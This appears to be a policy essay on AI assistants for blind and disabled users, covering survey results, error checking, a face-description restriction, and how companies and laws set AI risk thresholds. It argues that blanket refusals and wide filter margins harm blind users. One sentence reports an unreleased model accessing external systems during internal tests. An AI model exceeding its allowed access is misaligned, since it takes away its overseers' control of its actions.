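Few disabled people have ridden in a robotaxi, so most of those who want one are judging a benefit they have not experienced. AI assistants are much more common, and their users can report what has gone right and wrong. In the American Foundation for the Blind's 2025 survey, 94 of the 1,070 disabled respondents had ridden in a self-driving car, while about 470 had used AI to describe images. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) compares the disabled respondents' answers about AI tools with those of 665 people without disabilities.

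The survey defined AI broadly enough to include voice assistants such as Siri, automatic captions and apps that read text aloud, as well as chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some answers are therefore about tools much simpler than a general-purpose AI assistant.

### Who took part

The American Foundation for the Blind's *New AFB Survey Seeks Better Understanding of AI Usage* invited anyone over 18 living in the United States to respond. Groups such as Access Ready (2025) shared the invitation. By September, a version copied by a blogger, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is transforming the way we live, work, and connect* (2025), was "actively seeking" people without disabilities. In *Expanding the Evidence Base*, Baguhn (2025), one of the researchers, also invited the audience at an AI conference to respond.

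The respondents were therefore self-selected, and they were not typical Americans. All of them used AI at least occasionally, 72% had a bachelor's degree or more, and 84% had a job. People who tried an AI tool, found it useless and gave up are probably missing, which would make the tools look better than they are. The late appeal may also have recruited nondisabled people through different channels from disabled people, so the two groups may differ in more than disability. The foundation's two reports on the survey give different numbers of respondents who don't drive (269 in one, 502 in the other), so small differences in the results are weak evidence.

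An average over all disabled respondents can hide what blind people think, because "disabled" covers a wide range of conditions. About half of the disabled respondents had a chronic health condition, 43% had a mental health condition and 34% were blind or had low vision, and many selected more than one category.

Disabled people used AI more than nondisabled people for some tasks and less for others. For notes and writing, 58% of disabled people used it, compared with 64% of nondisabled people. But 44% of disabled people had used it for image descriptions, compared with 26% of nondisabled people. Among voice assistant users, 82% of blind and low-vision people dictated messages, compared with 54% of sighted people. As with self-driving cars, demand among disabled people is higher when the technology does something they can't easily do themselves.

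### Privacy and independence

In the American Foundation for the Blind's *Privacy Concerns*, respondents also weighed the privacy they might lose by using AI against the independence and efficiency they might gain. Privacy came first for 36% of disabled people and 43% of nondisabled people, but the most common answer in both groups was that the two matter equally. In the foundation's *AccessWorld Podcast, Episode 30*, Baguhn says disabled people's greater willingness to give up some privacy was "even more pronounced" among blind and low-vision people.

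This is the closest result on AI assistants to a measured trade-off, but it only gives a ranking and doesn't show how much of one thing people would give up for another. As with robotaxis, a larger benefit could explain the gap by itself. A sighted person who asks an AI assistant to read a letter saves a minute or two, whereas a blind person may no longer have to wait for somebody to read it to her.

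The answers to more specific questions are less clear-cut. Two of these questions, put only to people who used AI for image descriptions, were about whether they would rather have AI or a human read them something sensitive.

| Answer | Disabled people | Nondisabled people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy matters more than independence and efficiency | 36% | 43% |
| Prefers human tech support when sharing, say, an account number | 75% | 69% |

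| Answer from users of image description | BLV people | Sighted people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers AI to a human reader if the tool saves and shares nothing | 60% | 55% |
| Prefers AI to a human reader if images go to a tech company | 16% | 21% |

Disabled people were less protective of privacy than nondisabled people when the question was general, but slightly more protective when it involved an account number. Blind and low-vision (BLV) people were keener on AI than sighted people if it kept nothing, and less keen if a company received the images. Each of these gaps between BLV and sighted people was five points and could easily be chance, because only about 640 respondents used image description. Sending the images to a company cut support for AI by 44 percentage points among BLV people and 34 among sighted people, and these drops are far too large to be chance.

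The reversal makes sense, if it is real. Without AI, a blind woman has to show her bank statement to a relative, a neighbour or a volunteer. A tool that stores nothing lets her read it privately and independently, perhaps for the first time. The foundation's expert panel had predicted this. According to Baguhn's slides, its members agreed that blind users may prefer AI to a human for private reading if the cloud stores nothing. But if the images go to a company, she is still sharing her statement with strangers, and she may have many more documents to send than a sighted user does.

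Baguhn describes blind people as under pressure to give up more privacy than they would like, so the 36% should not be taken as permission to collect disabled people's data. Silverman and colleagues recommend AI that runs on the user's own device, which would mean many of them no longer had to choose between keeping their privacy and using AI.

### Harm from mistakes

The survey asked users of three kinds of tool whether the tool had ever made a mistake that hurt them or made their life harder. Among users of image description, 91 disabled and 15 nondisabled people described such a mistake. The gap is partly due to the number of users in each group. The survey included 1,070 disabled people, 44% of whom used image description, and 665 nondisabled people, 26% of whom did. That makes about 470 disabled users and 170 nondisabled ones. The number of users of the other tools can be estimated the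 same way.

| Tool | Disabled users who described harm | Nondisabled users who described harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice assistants | 121 of about 940 (13%) | 76 of about 590 (13%) |
| Captions | 72 of about 460 (16%) | 15 of about 260 (6%) |
| Image descriptions | 91 of about 470 (19%) | 15 of about 170 (9%) |

Disabled and non-disabled people were equally likely to describe harm from voice assistants, which nearly everybody uses, but disabled people were more than twice as likely to describe harm from captions and image descriptions. This counts against the idea that disabled people complain more, or that the survey attracted those with a grievance, since either would have raised their rate for voice assistants too.

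The figures count people who came to harm rather than mistakes per use. Suppose a blind man asks for 20 descriptions a week and a sighted man asks for two. If the blind man is twice as likely to have come to harm, each description he gets may still be safer than each one the sighted man gets. He is also more likely to use the tool for something important. The harms ranged from having to repeat a command to real danger.

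One respondent asked an AI tool to read the directions on a tube of skin medicine and got the answer "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Another used AI to read tax forms that a screen reader couldn't handle, and says the tool would have caused serious filing mistakes if a human hadn't checked. Automatic captions gave a third person the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony.

The 19% can only include mistakes that people found out about. The respondent who was told to chew a skin ointment came to no harm because the answer was obviously absurd, and has stopped using AI for such tasks. If the tool had said to apply the ointment four times a day instead of twice, the respondent might have done it and had no mistake to report.

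### Errors that nobody notices

Disabled users were more likely than nondisabled users to call image descriptions "mostly accurate" (56% versus 46%), even though more of them had been harmed. They were less likely to call captions mostly accurate (51% versus 59%). Silverman and colleagues take this as a sign that disabled people can detect errors in captions better than errors in image descriptions.

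That explanation fits image descriptions well, because a blind person can't check the description against the photo as a sighted person can. It fits captions less well, because deaf people can't check captions against the speech and so should also overrate them. But only 88 respondents were deaf or hard of hearing, so most of the roughly 460 disabled caption users could probably hear. Some may use captions to help them concentrate, and they would notice wrong words.

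Deaf people who use captions also get clues to mistakes that blind people who use photo descriptions don't. Captions are part of a conversation, so a wrong word often means that the sentence or the reply to it doesn't make sense. A photo description usually comes alone and in fluent prose, so a wrong detail reads as smoothly as a right one.

Other explanations are possible. People who previously had no descriptions at all may rate accuracy generously, and blind and sighted people probably photograph different things. The gaps are also only eight to ten points. The survey asked for opinions about accuracy but didn't measure it, so its results don't distinguish users who encountered few errors from those who failed to notice many.

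### Which errors blind people put up with

Researchers studied blind people's tolerance of errors well before chatbots could interpret images. Two studies looked at devices that guide blind people around large buildings, where some mistakes are unavoidable. In a 2016 poster, *Not All Errors are Created Equal*, 41 blind people said how far they would accept three types of error, and their answers depended on the type and the setting. *Embracing Errors* (Abdolrahmani, Easley and colleagues, 2017) found that blind people accepted errors with little at stake but rejected those that could bring social stigma, such as a device confusing the signs on the men's and women's toilets.

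People ranked walking into the wrong toilet among the unacceptable mistakes even though it injures nobody, so the harm they weigh (H in the simple rule) includes embarrassment. A developer who counted only injuries would misjudge their tolerance for mistakes.

For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people in autumn 2023 about how they check what AI tells them. All of them used AI tools daily or weekly, mostly older apps that read text and recognise objects. Seven also used Be My AI, a feature of the Be My Eyes app that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe photos.

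The users tolerated errors that they could correct from context. One was so used to hearing web addresses end in "dot corn" that they no longer noticed correcting it, and another worked out that "Heetos" meant Cheetos. Plausible errors caused more trouble. An app read "10/01" on some paperwork as 1 October when the deadline was 10 January, and nothing in the sentence showed that the date was wrong.

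The visually impaired users advised beginners to try the tools where a mistake would do no harm. One person asked Be My AI to describe a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Some checked answers with their other senses, for instance by shaking a can to tell beans from corn, or compared the results of several apps. When accuracy really mattered, they asked a sighted person they trusted. They avoided AI for some tasks, such as looking for stains on clothes, because they had no good way to check the answer.

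Having to check an assistant's output reduces its benefit. If a blind woman asks her neighbour to confirm every label her assistant reads, she is as dependent on the neighbour as before. The assistant helps her most when she can safely skip the check, and she has to learn from experience when that is. The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed were divided about whether it would help if the assistant stated how confident it was. Some thought this would let them discard bad results quickly, and others thought it would slow them down.

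Some blind people also get worse results than others. One interviewee found that the apps rarely supported Khmer, and that Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for blind people, had described a traditional Cambodian dancer on a T-shirt as an animal. Alharbi and colleagues cite estimates that commercial software reads printed English with 99% accuracy and printed Arabic with less than 75%. An error rate averaged over all blind users would be a poor estimate for readers of either language.

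People can miss many of an AI's errors even when they check carefully. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, had 12 blind and low-vision people look for mistakes made by an object recogniser. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) describes what appears to be the same test, which used foods such as soft drinks, crisps and tins. The participants caught only half of the errors, even after several attempts, possibly because the packages had similar shapes and sizes.

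What matters to a user is how often an error gets past her:

chance that an answer misleads her = chance of an error × chance that she misses it.

Suppose an assistant misreads 2% of labels. A sighted user with the bottle in her hand might miss one error in ten, so 0.2% of the answers mislead her. If a blind user misses half of the errors, 1% of the answers mislead her, five times as many. These figures are invented, but when an assistant's mistakes are easier to see than to hear, a blind user runs a greater risk than a sighted user of the same product, even though the error rate is the same.

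### Better models and fewer doubts

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) is a diary study of blind and low-vision people who used an app that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants asked follow-up questions in 68% of their 551 entries. The app described images accurately, and participants trusted it more than people in the researchers' previous study had trusted a simpler captioning program.

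The follow-up answers were much worse. When people asked about text and graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained at least one hallucination, meaning a detail that the model had made up or got wrong. Typical errors were a wrong address, a wrong cooking time and a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Unlike the instruction to chew an ointment, a wrong dose like this sounds reasonable. High trust and subtle errors are a bad combination, and this study is stronger evidence of it than the survey because the researchers checked the answers.

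GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But users who rarely find errors have less reason to keep checking for them. If the error rate fell from 2% to 0.5% while the share of errors that a blind user misses rose from 50% to 90%, the share of answers that mislead her would fall from 1% to 0.45%. The new model would mislead her less often, but the improvement would be smaller than the drop in its error rate suggests.

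In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), eight blind or visually impaired people tried everyday tasks using ChatGPT with live video from a phone camera. Its answers often drew on general knowledge instead of what was in front of the user, so a description that fits most kitchens could be wrong for the user's own.

Several groups are trying to make checking easier. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) proposes showing users where different models' descriptions of the same image disagree. This automates the comparison blind people already make when they run a photo through several apps. It should work well for errors that only one model makes, but if every model misreads the same smudged digit, their agreement will be falsely reassuring.

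*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) reviews research in which blind people sometimes treated AI as more authoritative than it is. It also describes ImageExplorer, a system that let blind people explore an image by touch, layer by layer, and left them more sceptical of AI errors than captions did. The prototype in *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) answers questions about scientific documents and identifies the parts each answer came from, but the researchers caution that going back to the original PDF to check may not be practical for a blind reader. They want developers to assess helpfulness, correctness and ease of checking separately, since an answer can seem helpful and still be wrong.

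Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, found that many disabled people were sceptical of generative AI but kept using it out of necessity. High usage is therefore poor evidence that disabled people find the error rate acceptable. To learn which errors they accept, developers will have to ask them about particular errors in particular settings, as the navigation researchers did.

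### Blurred faces

Sometimes the assistant refuses to answer. Be My Eyes began testing Be My AI with OpenAI in March 2023. According to OpenAI, the test grew from nearly 200 blind and low-vision people to 16,000 by September, and testers requested 25,000 descriptions a day. During the test, the app stopped describing people's faces.

Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* gives the company's reasons for withholding its model's ability to identify some public figures from photos. Releasing it would have gone beyond what American technology companies generally considered acceptable, and Illinois and parts of Europe require consent before a company uses biometric data such as a faceprint. OpenAI also worried that the model would comment inappropriately on a person's gender or emotional state. Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI policy researcher, added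 that it might give the wrong name to someone on the verge of fame.

An AI app told Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, which bottle in a hotel bathroom was the shampoo, but it would not describe faces. He was disappointed and felt that he should have the same access to information about faces as a sighted person. Be My Eyes supported his view in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), where it asked for basic descriptions of faces, not for the app to identify anyone. Without these descriptions, blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos, and testers said the omission widened cultural gaps that they wanted to close.

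Like a strict limit on robotaxis, this rule takes almost nothing from the default user, who can look at the photo herself, but it leaves a blind user without the information.

OpenAI was also protecting bystanders, such as people in the background of a photo. A bystander has a strong reason to object to an app that tells a stranger her name, but a much weaker reason to object to one that says she has grey hair and glasses, which any sighted person could see. A rule that blocked names and allowed descriptions would have met most of OpenAI's concerns and most of the testers' wishes.

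It would not have met all of them, because describing a face can involve interpreting it. Calling someone "happy" rather than "smiling" is a guess about their feelings, and stating their gender is sometimes a guess too. These guesses are among the things a sighted person picks up at a glance and a blind person may most want to know, but the app can get them wrong and the user can't check.

OpenAI has evidently relaxed the limit since then. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* describes how Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist, uses Be My Eyes to assess her own appearance, one of the uses the 2023 testers had asked for. Her experience doesn't show what the app is now allowed to say about a stranger's face or mood. This use also raises a new worry that models trained on conventional standards of beauty will apply those standards to blind users. Costabel can't check the app's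 description in a mirror, though she can ask one of its human volunteers for a second opinion.

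## Where the comparison between self-driving cars and AI assistants holds and fails

Washington's council held a ten-hour public hearing on its robotaxi bill, but OpenAI decided by itself what Be My AI could say about faces, and blind testers objected afterwards. AI companies still set most safety thresholds for their own products, including those for the worst harms.

### Who sets AI thresholds now

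Developers set product thresholds in usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model (the trained system underneath an assistant), and in specifications of how the model should behave. Governments mostly require them to disclose these choices. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers must publish any general restrictions on the use of a new advanced model. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must tell the EU's AI Office which topics a model should refuse instructions on. Neither document sets rules for how accurately an assistant must read a label or when it may refuse to describe a photo.

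Governments want more from developers on severe risks, but they still let each company decide what level is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues report that 16 companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". The European code, a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act, sets out a procedure for doing this. Its drafters expected the Act's rules on severe risk to cover only 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs the code may release a model only if the model's large-scale risks are "determined to be acceptable", and the company makes that determination itself. It defines measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what models can do, decides which tiers are acceptable, adds a safety margin and justifies the result to the AI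 Office.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that setting the tiers in advance stops a company from relaxing its limits just before a release. A company can still revise them, as long as it records the change and the reason.

California's law requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. It counts a risk as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These figures define how severe the harm must be without limiting how likely it may be.

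New York came closer to such a limit. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the original RAISE Act forbade large developers to release a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". That wording could have let a court decide which risks were unreasonable. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that removed the ban, so the law that takes effect in January 2027 relies on disclosure, as California's does. The law resembles companies' rules because, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, companies' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

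| | Who decides what is acceptable | Do benefits count? | Role of affected people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code | The developer | Not in the acceptance test | Developers may survey lay people, including vulnerable groups |
| California law | The developer | Only in the law's opening statement of principles | Anyone can report a serious incident |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee | Not in the acceptance test | The company may consult experts and "other stakeholders" |
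| Anthropic | The chief executive and a safety officer, sometimes also the board and a trust | Yes | The company usually seeks feedback from outside experts |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* rules out releasing a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable levels", but gives no probability. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can approve or reject.

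Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is closer to the simple rule. The company promises to explain in regular reports whether the risks of its models are "justified by corresponding benefits". These are benefits to the world, and the policy doesn't require the company to work out who receives them. A large gain for blind users could therefore go unnoticed in the total, or the company could use it to make a weak case look better.

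*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends a clearer limit that states the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of economic damage. It gave one developer a score of 0% for how it set its limit, after finding no evidence that the company had consulted the public or regulators.

A company that wanted to follow the public's judgement of acceptable risk would have little to go on, because surveys of AI risk tend to ask people how likely a disaster is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it. These figures are estimates of p, the probability of harm, and don't show how much risk the audience would accept.

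Experts don't agree on an estimate of p either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites one researcher who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99% and another who considers it effectively zero.

Researchers could adapt the Chinese traffic survey to ask about an AI disaster of a stated size, but the answers might vary enormously. Even in industries with decades of practice, limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion, according to Koessler and colleagues.

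### What carries over from cars

A limit designed for people with good alternatives can harm people without them, whether it applies to a car or an assistant. The harm is easy to overlook with an assistant because a refusal looks safe. If an assistant answers a question about a medicine bottle with "I can't be certain, please check the packaging", a sighted user can do that, but a blind user who can't read the packaging is left without an answer.

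The simple rule works here with one addition, because users miss different shares of an assistant's errors. Suppose again, using invented figures throughout, that a sighted user misses one error in ten and a blind user misses half, and that a wrong dose is equally bad for both. Having the assistant read the label aloud is worth 0.5 units to the sighted user, who could read it herself, and 10 to the blind user, who would otherwise have to wait for a neighbour to read it.

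| | Sighted user | Blind user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit of hearing the label (B) | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harm of a wrong dose (H) | 500 | 500 |
| Highest acceptable chance of being misled (B ÷ H) | 0.1% | 2% |
| Share of errors missed | 10% | 50% |
| Highest acceptable error rate | 1% | 4% |

If the assistant misreads 2% of labels, only the blind user has good reason to rely on it, even though it misleads her more often than it misleads the sighted user. Each label leaves her 5 units better off on average (a benefit of 10 minus an expected harm of 5). A developer who designs for the default user will require an error rate of at most 1% and switch the feature off, which leaves the sighted user no worse off.

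The objection about bad options also applies to AI assistants. The blind user benefits so much from the assistant partly because drug companies and pharmacies print instructions that she can't read. If every bottle had a reliable audio label, her B would fall, and she should become as strict about the assistant as anyone else.

### Where cars are a poor guide

Regulators can compare self-driving cars with human drivers by crashes per mile. An AI assistant can give a wrong dose, reveal a secret, insult somebody or help a criminal, and no single rate covers all of these. Researchers could measure a human baseline for some tasks, such as how often sighted volunteers misread medicine labels. But there is no obvious human equivalent of a system that answers millions of people's questions on subjects from tax to viruses.

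The baseline for severe AI risks is particularly hard to choose. Koessler and colleagues suggest that where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, a threshold should usually limit the increase. They then ask whether to measure that increase from a world without AI or from one that already contains other companies' models. If every developer counts only the risk it adds to that from its competitors' models, they can all behave recklessly and blame one another. This would be like a robotaxi company comparing its cars only with other robotaxis.

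Anthropic's policy illustrates this problem. The company used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. When this kind of argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps govern the company must also approve.

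Even with a good baseline, the risk would be hard to estimate. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before companies continue training their most advanced models. OpenAI acknowledged that these arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

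A crash leaves a damaged car and usually a report, but blind users never notice many of an assistant's everyday errors, so complaints will understate how common they are. Developers have to look for those errors by testing the assistant on photos whose correct answers they know.

Such tests take much less effort than test driving. If an assistant reads the labels in 300 photos without a mistake, its developer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate on similar photos is below 1%. The 250,000 miles of test driving in Washington's bill would have shown far less about a car. But the photos should come from blind people. Their pictures are more likely to be blurred or to cut off part of the text, so a test with clear studio photos would not measure the risk they face.

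Unlike a car, an assistant can apply a different threshold for each user, but only within limits. A personal setting changes what the assistant does for that user, but the underlying model may be able to do much more, and criminals look for ways around the restrictions. Once a company releases a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, people everywhere share the risk.

Those people have even less say than a pedestrian in Washington, who can at least vote for the council. Koessler and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators consider the danger to individuals within one mile of a power station and to the population within 50 miles. For AI, they think the area may have to be unlimited, because companies sell their services worldwide and harm can happen anywhere. A farmer in Kenya, for example, has no vote in California or the EU and may never have used an assistant.

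### When nobody can check a claim

A robotaxi company doesn't need to know whether its passenger is blind. An AI company that gave blind users special permissions would need to know which users are blind, and it usually has only the user's word. People who are willing to lie could therefore use any exception made for disabled people.

How much this matters depends on what a liar could do with it. Ignoring any harm from honest use, an exception does more good than harm if

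honest users × gain to each > liars × extra harm from each.

Suppose 10,000 blind people would each gain 10 units a year from an exception, and 100 other people would lie to get it. The total gain is 100,000 units, so the exception is worthwhile as long as the average liar causes less than 1,000 units of extra harm.

A sighted person who pretends to be blind to have a medicine label read aloud harms nobody else. But if the exception lets an assistant name strangers in photos, some of the liars may be stalkers. If a death counts as 1,000,000 units, as in the robotaxi example, just one liar in 1,000 using the feature to find and kill somebody would cancel the whole gain. If an exception gave real help with weapons, one liar could do enough harm to make it unacceptable.

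Only extra harm counts, so it matters what liars can already do. If a stalker can easily identify the same woman with another service, refusing blind users protects her very little. (The developers of both services can of course make the same excuse, which is the baseline problem again.)

A company could demand proof of disability instead. That would take up blind people's time, intrude on their privacy and exclude those without a formal diagnosis. It also wouldn't stop a blind stalker. Checking a user's purpose makes more sense where the danger is great. Anthropic already plans to exempt some trusted users from the automatic filters that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. Such checks are reasonable for a virologist but absurd for someone who wants to know what is in a tin.

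For harmless requests, the developer should offer the feature to everyone without asking who is blind. For dangerous ones, it shouldn't accept an unchecked claim from anyone. The hard cases are those where the danger to others is moderate and disabled people have much more to gain than other users.

### Three requests

The table sets out whose judgement each view would follow for three requests to an assistant.

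| | Read a medicine label | Describe a stranger's face | Explain dangerous biology in general terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gains most | Blind users | Blind users | Students, especially those who can't read the usual sources |
| Who is exposed | The user and anyone in her care | The stranger | Potentially everyone |
| One threshold for everyone | The public's, or a benchmark such as a careful sighted reader | The public's, or a benchmark such as what a passer-by can see | The public's, or a benchmark such as what a library contains |
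| More weight to those who gain most | Blind users' | Blind users' | That of students who lack other access |
| Those who bear the risk | Mostly the user's | The stranger's | The general public's |
| Thresholds that vary with the user | Each user's | Each user's on wording and detail only | Each user's on the level of explanation only |

When a blind user has an AI assistant read a medicine label, she gets the benefit and bears most of the risk, so three of the four views would let her decide whether that risk is acceptable. The fourth, a single threshold, could also suit her if the benchmark were a sighted helper reading aloud. The case is harder if the medicine is for her son, who is exposed to an error without having chosen the assistant. But parents already make such decisions for their children, and she would have to make this one with or without AI.

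Even by her own judgement, she will sometimes be better off without an answer. If a wrong dose of some drug would be ten times as harmful (5,000 units), she should accept an error rate of at most 0.4%, so an assistant that misreads 2% of labels isn't good enough. The assistant has to identify the drug before it can apply a stricter limit, and it may misread the name. A barcode can help identify the product, but not the instructions a pharmacist has added for one patient.

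The developer also has better options than answering or refusing. For example, the assistant could ask for a second photo and compare the two readings, which would take the blind user a few seconds. If half of its errors recur in the second reading, the rate of undetected errors falls from 2% to 1%, and her expected harm falls from 5 units to 2.5. A vague warning on every answer would also take up her time, but it wouldn't tell her which readings to doubt.

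**The stranger's face.** When an AI assistant describes a stranger to a blind user, the stranger is the one exposed, so people who would defer to blind users' judgement of the risk may disagree with people who would defer to the stranger's. Comparing the assistant with a passer-by settles part of the dispute, since that benchmark allows the basic descriptions that Be My AI's testers asked for. The stranger can still object if a company keeps his picture, because a passer-by who glances at him doesn't keep one. A developer could meet that objection by deleting the image once the assistant has described him.

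A passer-by can't usually tell his name, so the same benchmark would rule out naming him. The blind user would still be worse off in one respect, because a sighted person can recognise friends across a room. Her friends could solve this by agreeing to let her assistant recognise them. She would then get the names she most often needs, and strangers would stay anonymous unless they agreed too. This also avoids the problem of users falsely claiming to be blind, because the assistant would need the consent of the person in the picture, whatever the user's eyesight.

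Telling a blind user what mood a stranger seems to be in is less dangerous to him than telling her his name, and she bears much of the harm if the guess is wrong. She could reasonably choose whether to hear such guesses, provided the assistant presents them as guesses.

**Dangerous biology.** Suppose a blind student asks an AI assistant why some viruses spread through the air and others don't, and asks it to describe a diagram in her textbook. Her sighted classmates can see the diagram. An attacker can too, so the description would give him almost nothing new.

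Current rules allow such an answer. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. The lowest of OpenAI's three risk tiers for biology covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information, or only minor help. A model reaches the second tier if it can give novices with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat.

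The California wording doesn't account for disabled people's unequal access to public information. Sighted people can use a printed diagram, but a blind student may have no equivalent source. The assistant therefore makes a large difference to her, even though it adds almost nothing for a sighted attacker. A developer who measures an answer's usefulness by what it adds for the default user will conclude that refusing does no harm.

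If she asks how to make a virus more dangerous, all four views support refusal. The answer could put the public at risk, and being blind gives her no greater need for it than a sighted student has. A blind virologist may have a legitimate need for the information, and she should get access through the same checks as her sighted colleagues. The developer's duty to her is to make sure she can complete the application for access with a screen reader.

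This request involves both product thresholds and severe-risk thresholds. The severe-risk threshold determines which help the model must not give. The developer then decides how far below that threshold the filters should start blocking, and a wide margin will block many harmless questions. If a filter wrongly blocks 1 in 100 biology questions, a sighted student can open a book instead, but a blind student may have to wait for help. Developers could measure how often their filters block descriptions of ordinary textbook pages, and narrow the margin where this would not let dangerous answers through.

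### Do severe-risk thresholds make disabled people wait?

Strict thresholds can also delay whole models. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one kind of advanced training after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. If the next model would have read labels more accurately, blind people go without that improvement while they wait. A delay to medical research could be much worse, because someone with a progressive eye disease may permanently lose sight that an earlier treatment would have saved.

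These losses belong in the calculation. Suppose a three-month delay would make 5 million disabled users lose 20 units each, or 100 million units in total, but would also prevent an increase in the chance of an attack that kills a million people. If each death counts as a loss of 1,000,000 units, the attack would cause a loss of 1 trillion units. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it prevents an increase of more than 0.01 percentage points.

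Other users also lose from the delay. If 500 million of them lose 1 unit each, the total loss rises to 600 million units and the break-even point to 0.06%. Disabled people are about 1% of users but bear a sixth of the loss. If the delay removes only half of the added risk, the break-even point doubles again, to 0.12%. These invented figures could support either side, and real estimates of the probability are so uncertain that nobody should treat such a calculation as decisive. It shows that a delay can be a mistake if the danger is unlikely enough, and that a large benefit to disabled people can still be too small to justify a release.

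A total also doesn't show who bears the risk. Most of the million dead would never have agreed to trade their safety for better assistants. Many would be disabled themselves, and an attack that disrupted hospitals or power supplies could be especially dangerous for people who depend on daily care or electrical equipment. Other industries give more protection to people who are vulnerable in this way. Koessler and colleagues cite American oil and gas facilities, which must meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

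Developers also have ways other than delay to meet a severe-risk threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company responded by adding stronger safeguards for the release. The European code encourages developers to find targeted methods, such as ones that reduce biological danger without unduly reducing a model's usefulness for medicine. Vetted researchers could work on an eye disease with a model that the public can't yet use.

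Reading a label doesn't require the ability to break into computers, so a developer can often add better image reading to an existing model while holding back a more dangerous one. A company that says it must release its most powerful system for the sake of blind users should explain why it can't do this. Otherwise it is open to Rua-Mae Williams's complaint about self-driving cars, that companies use disabled people to deflect criticism. The objection to delay is strongest where the benefit and the danger come from the same ability and no safeguard can separate them. Even then, a person who is losing her sight can say better than anyone how the delay harms her, but she can't accept the risk of an epidemic on behalf of everyone else.
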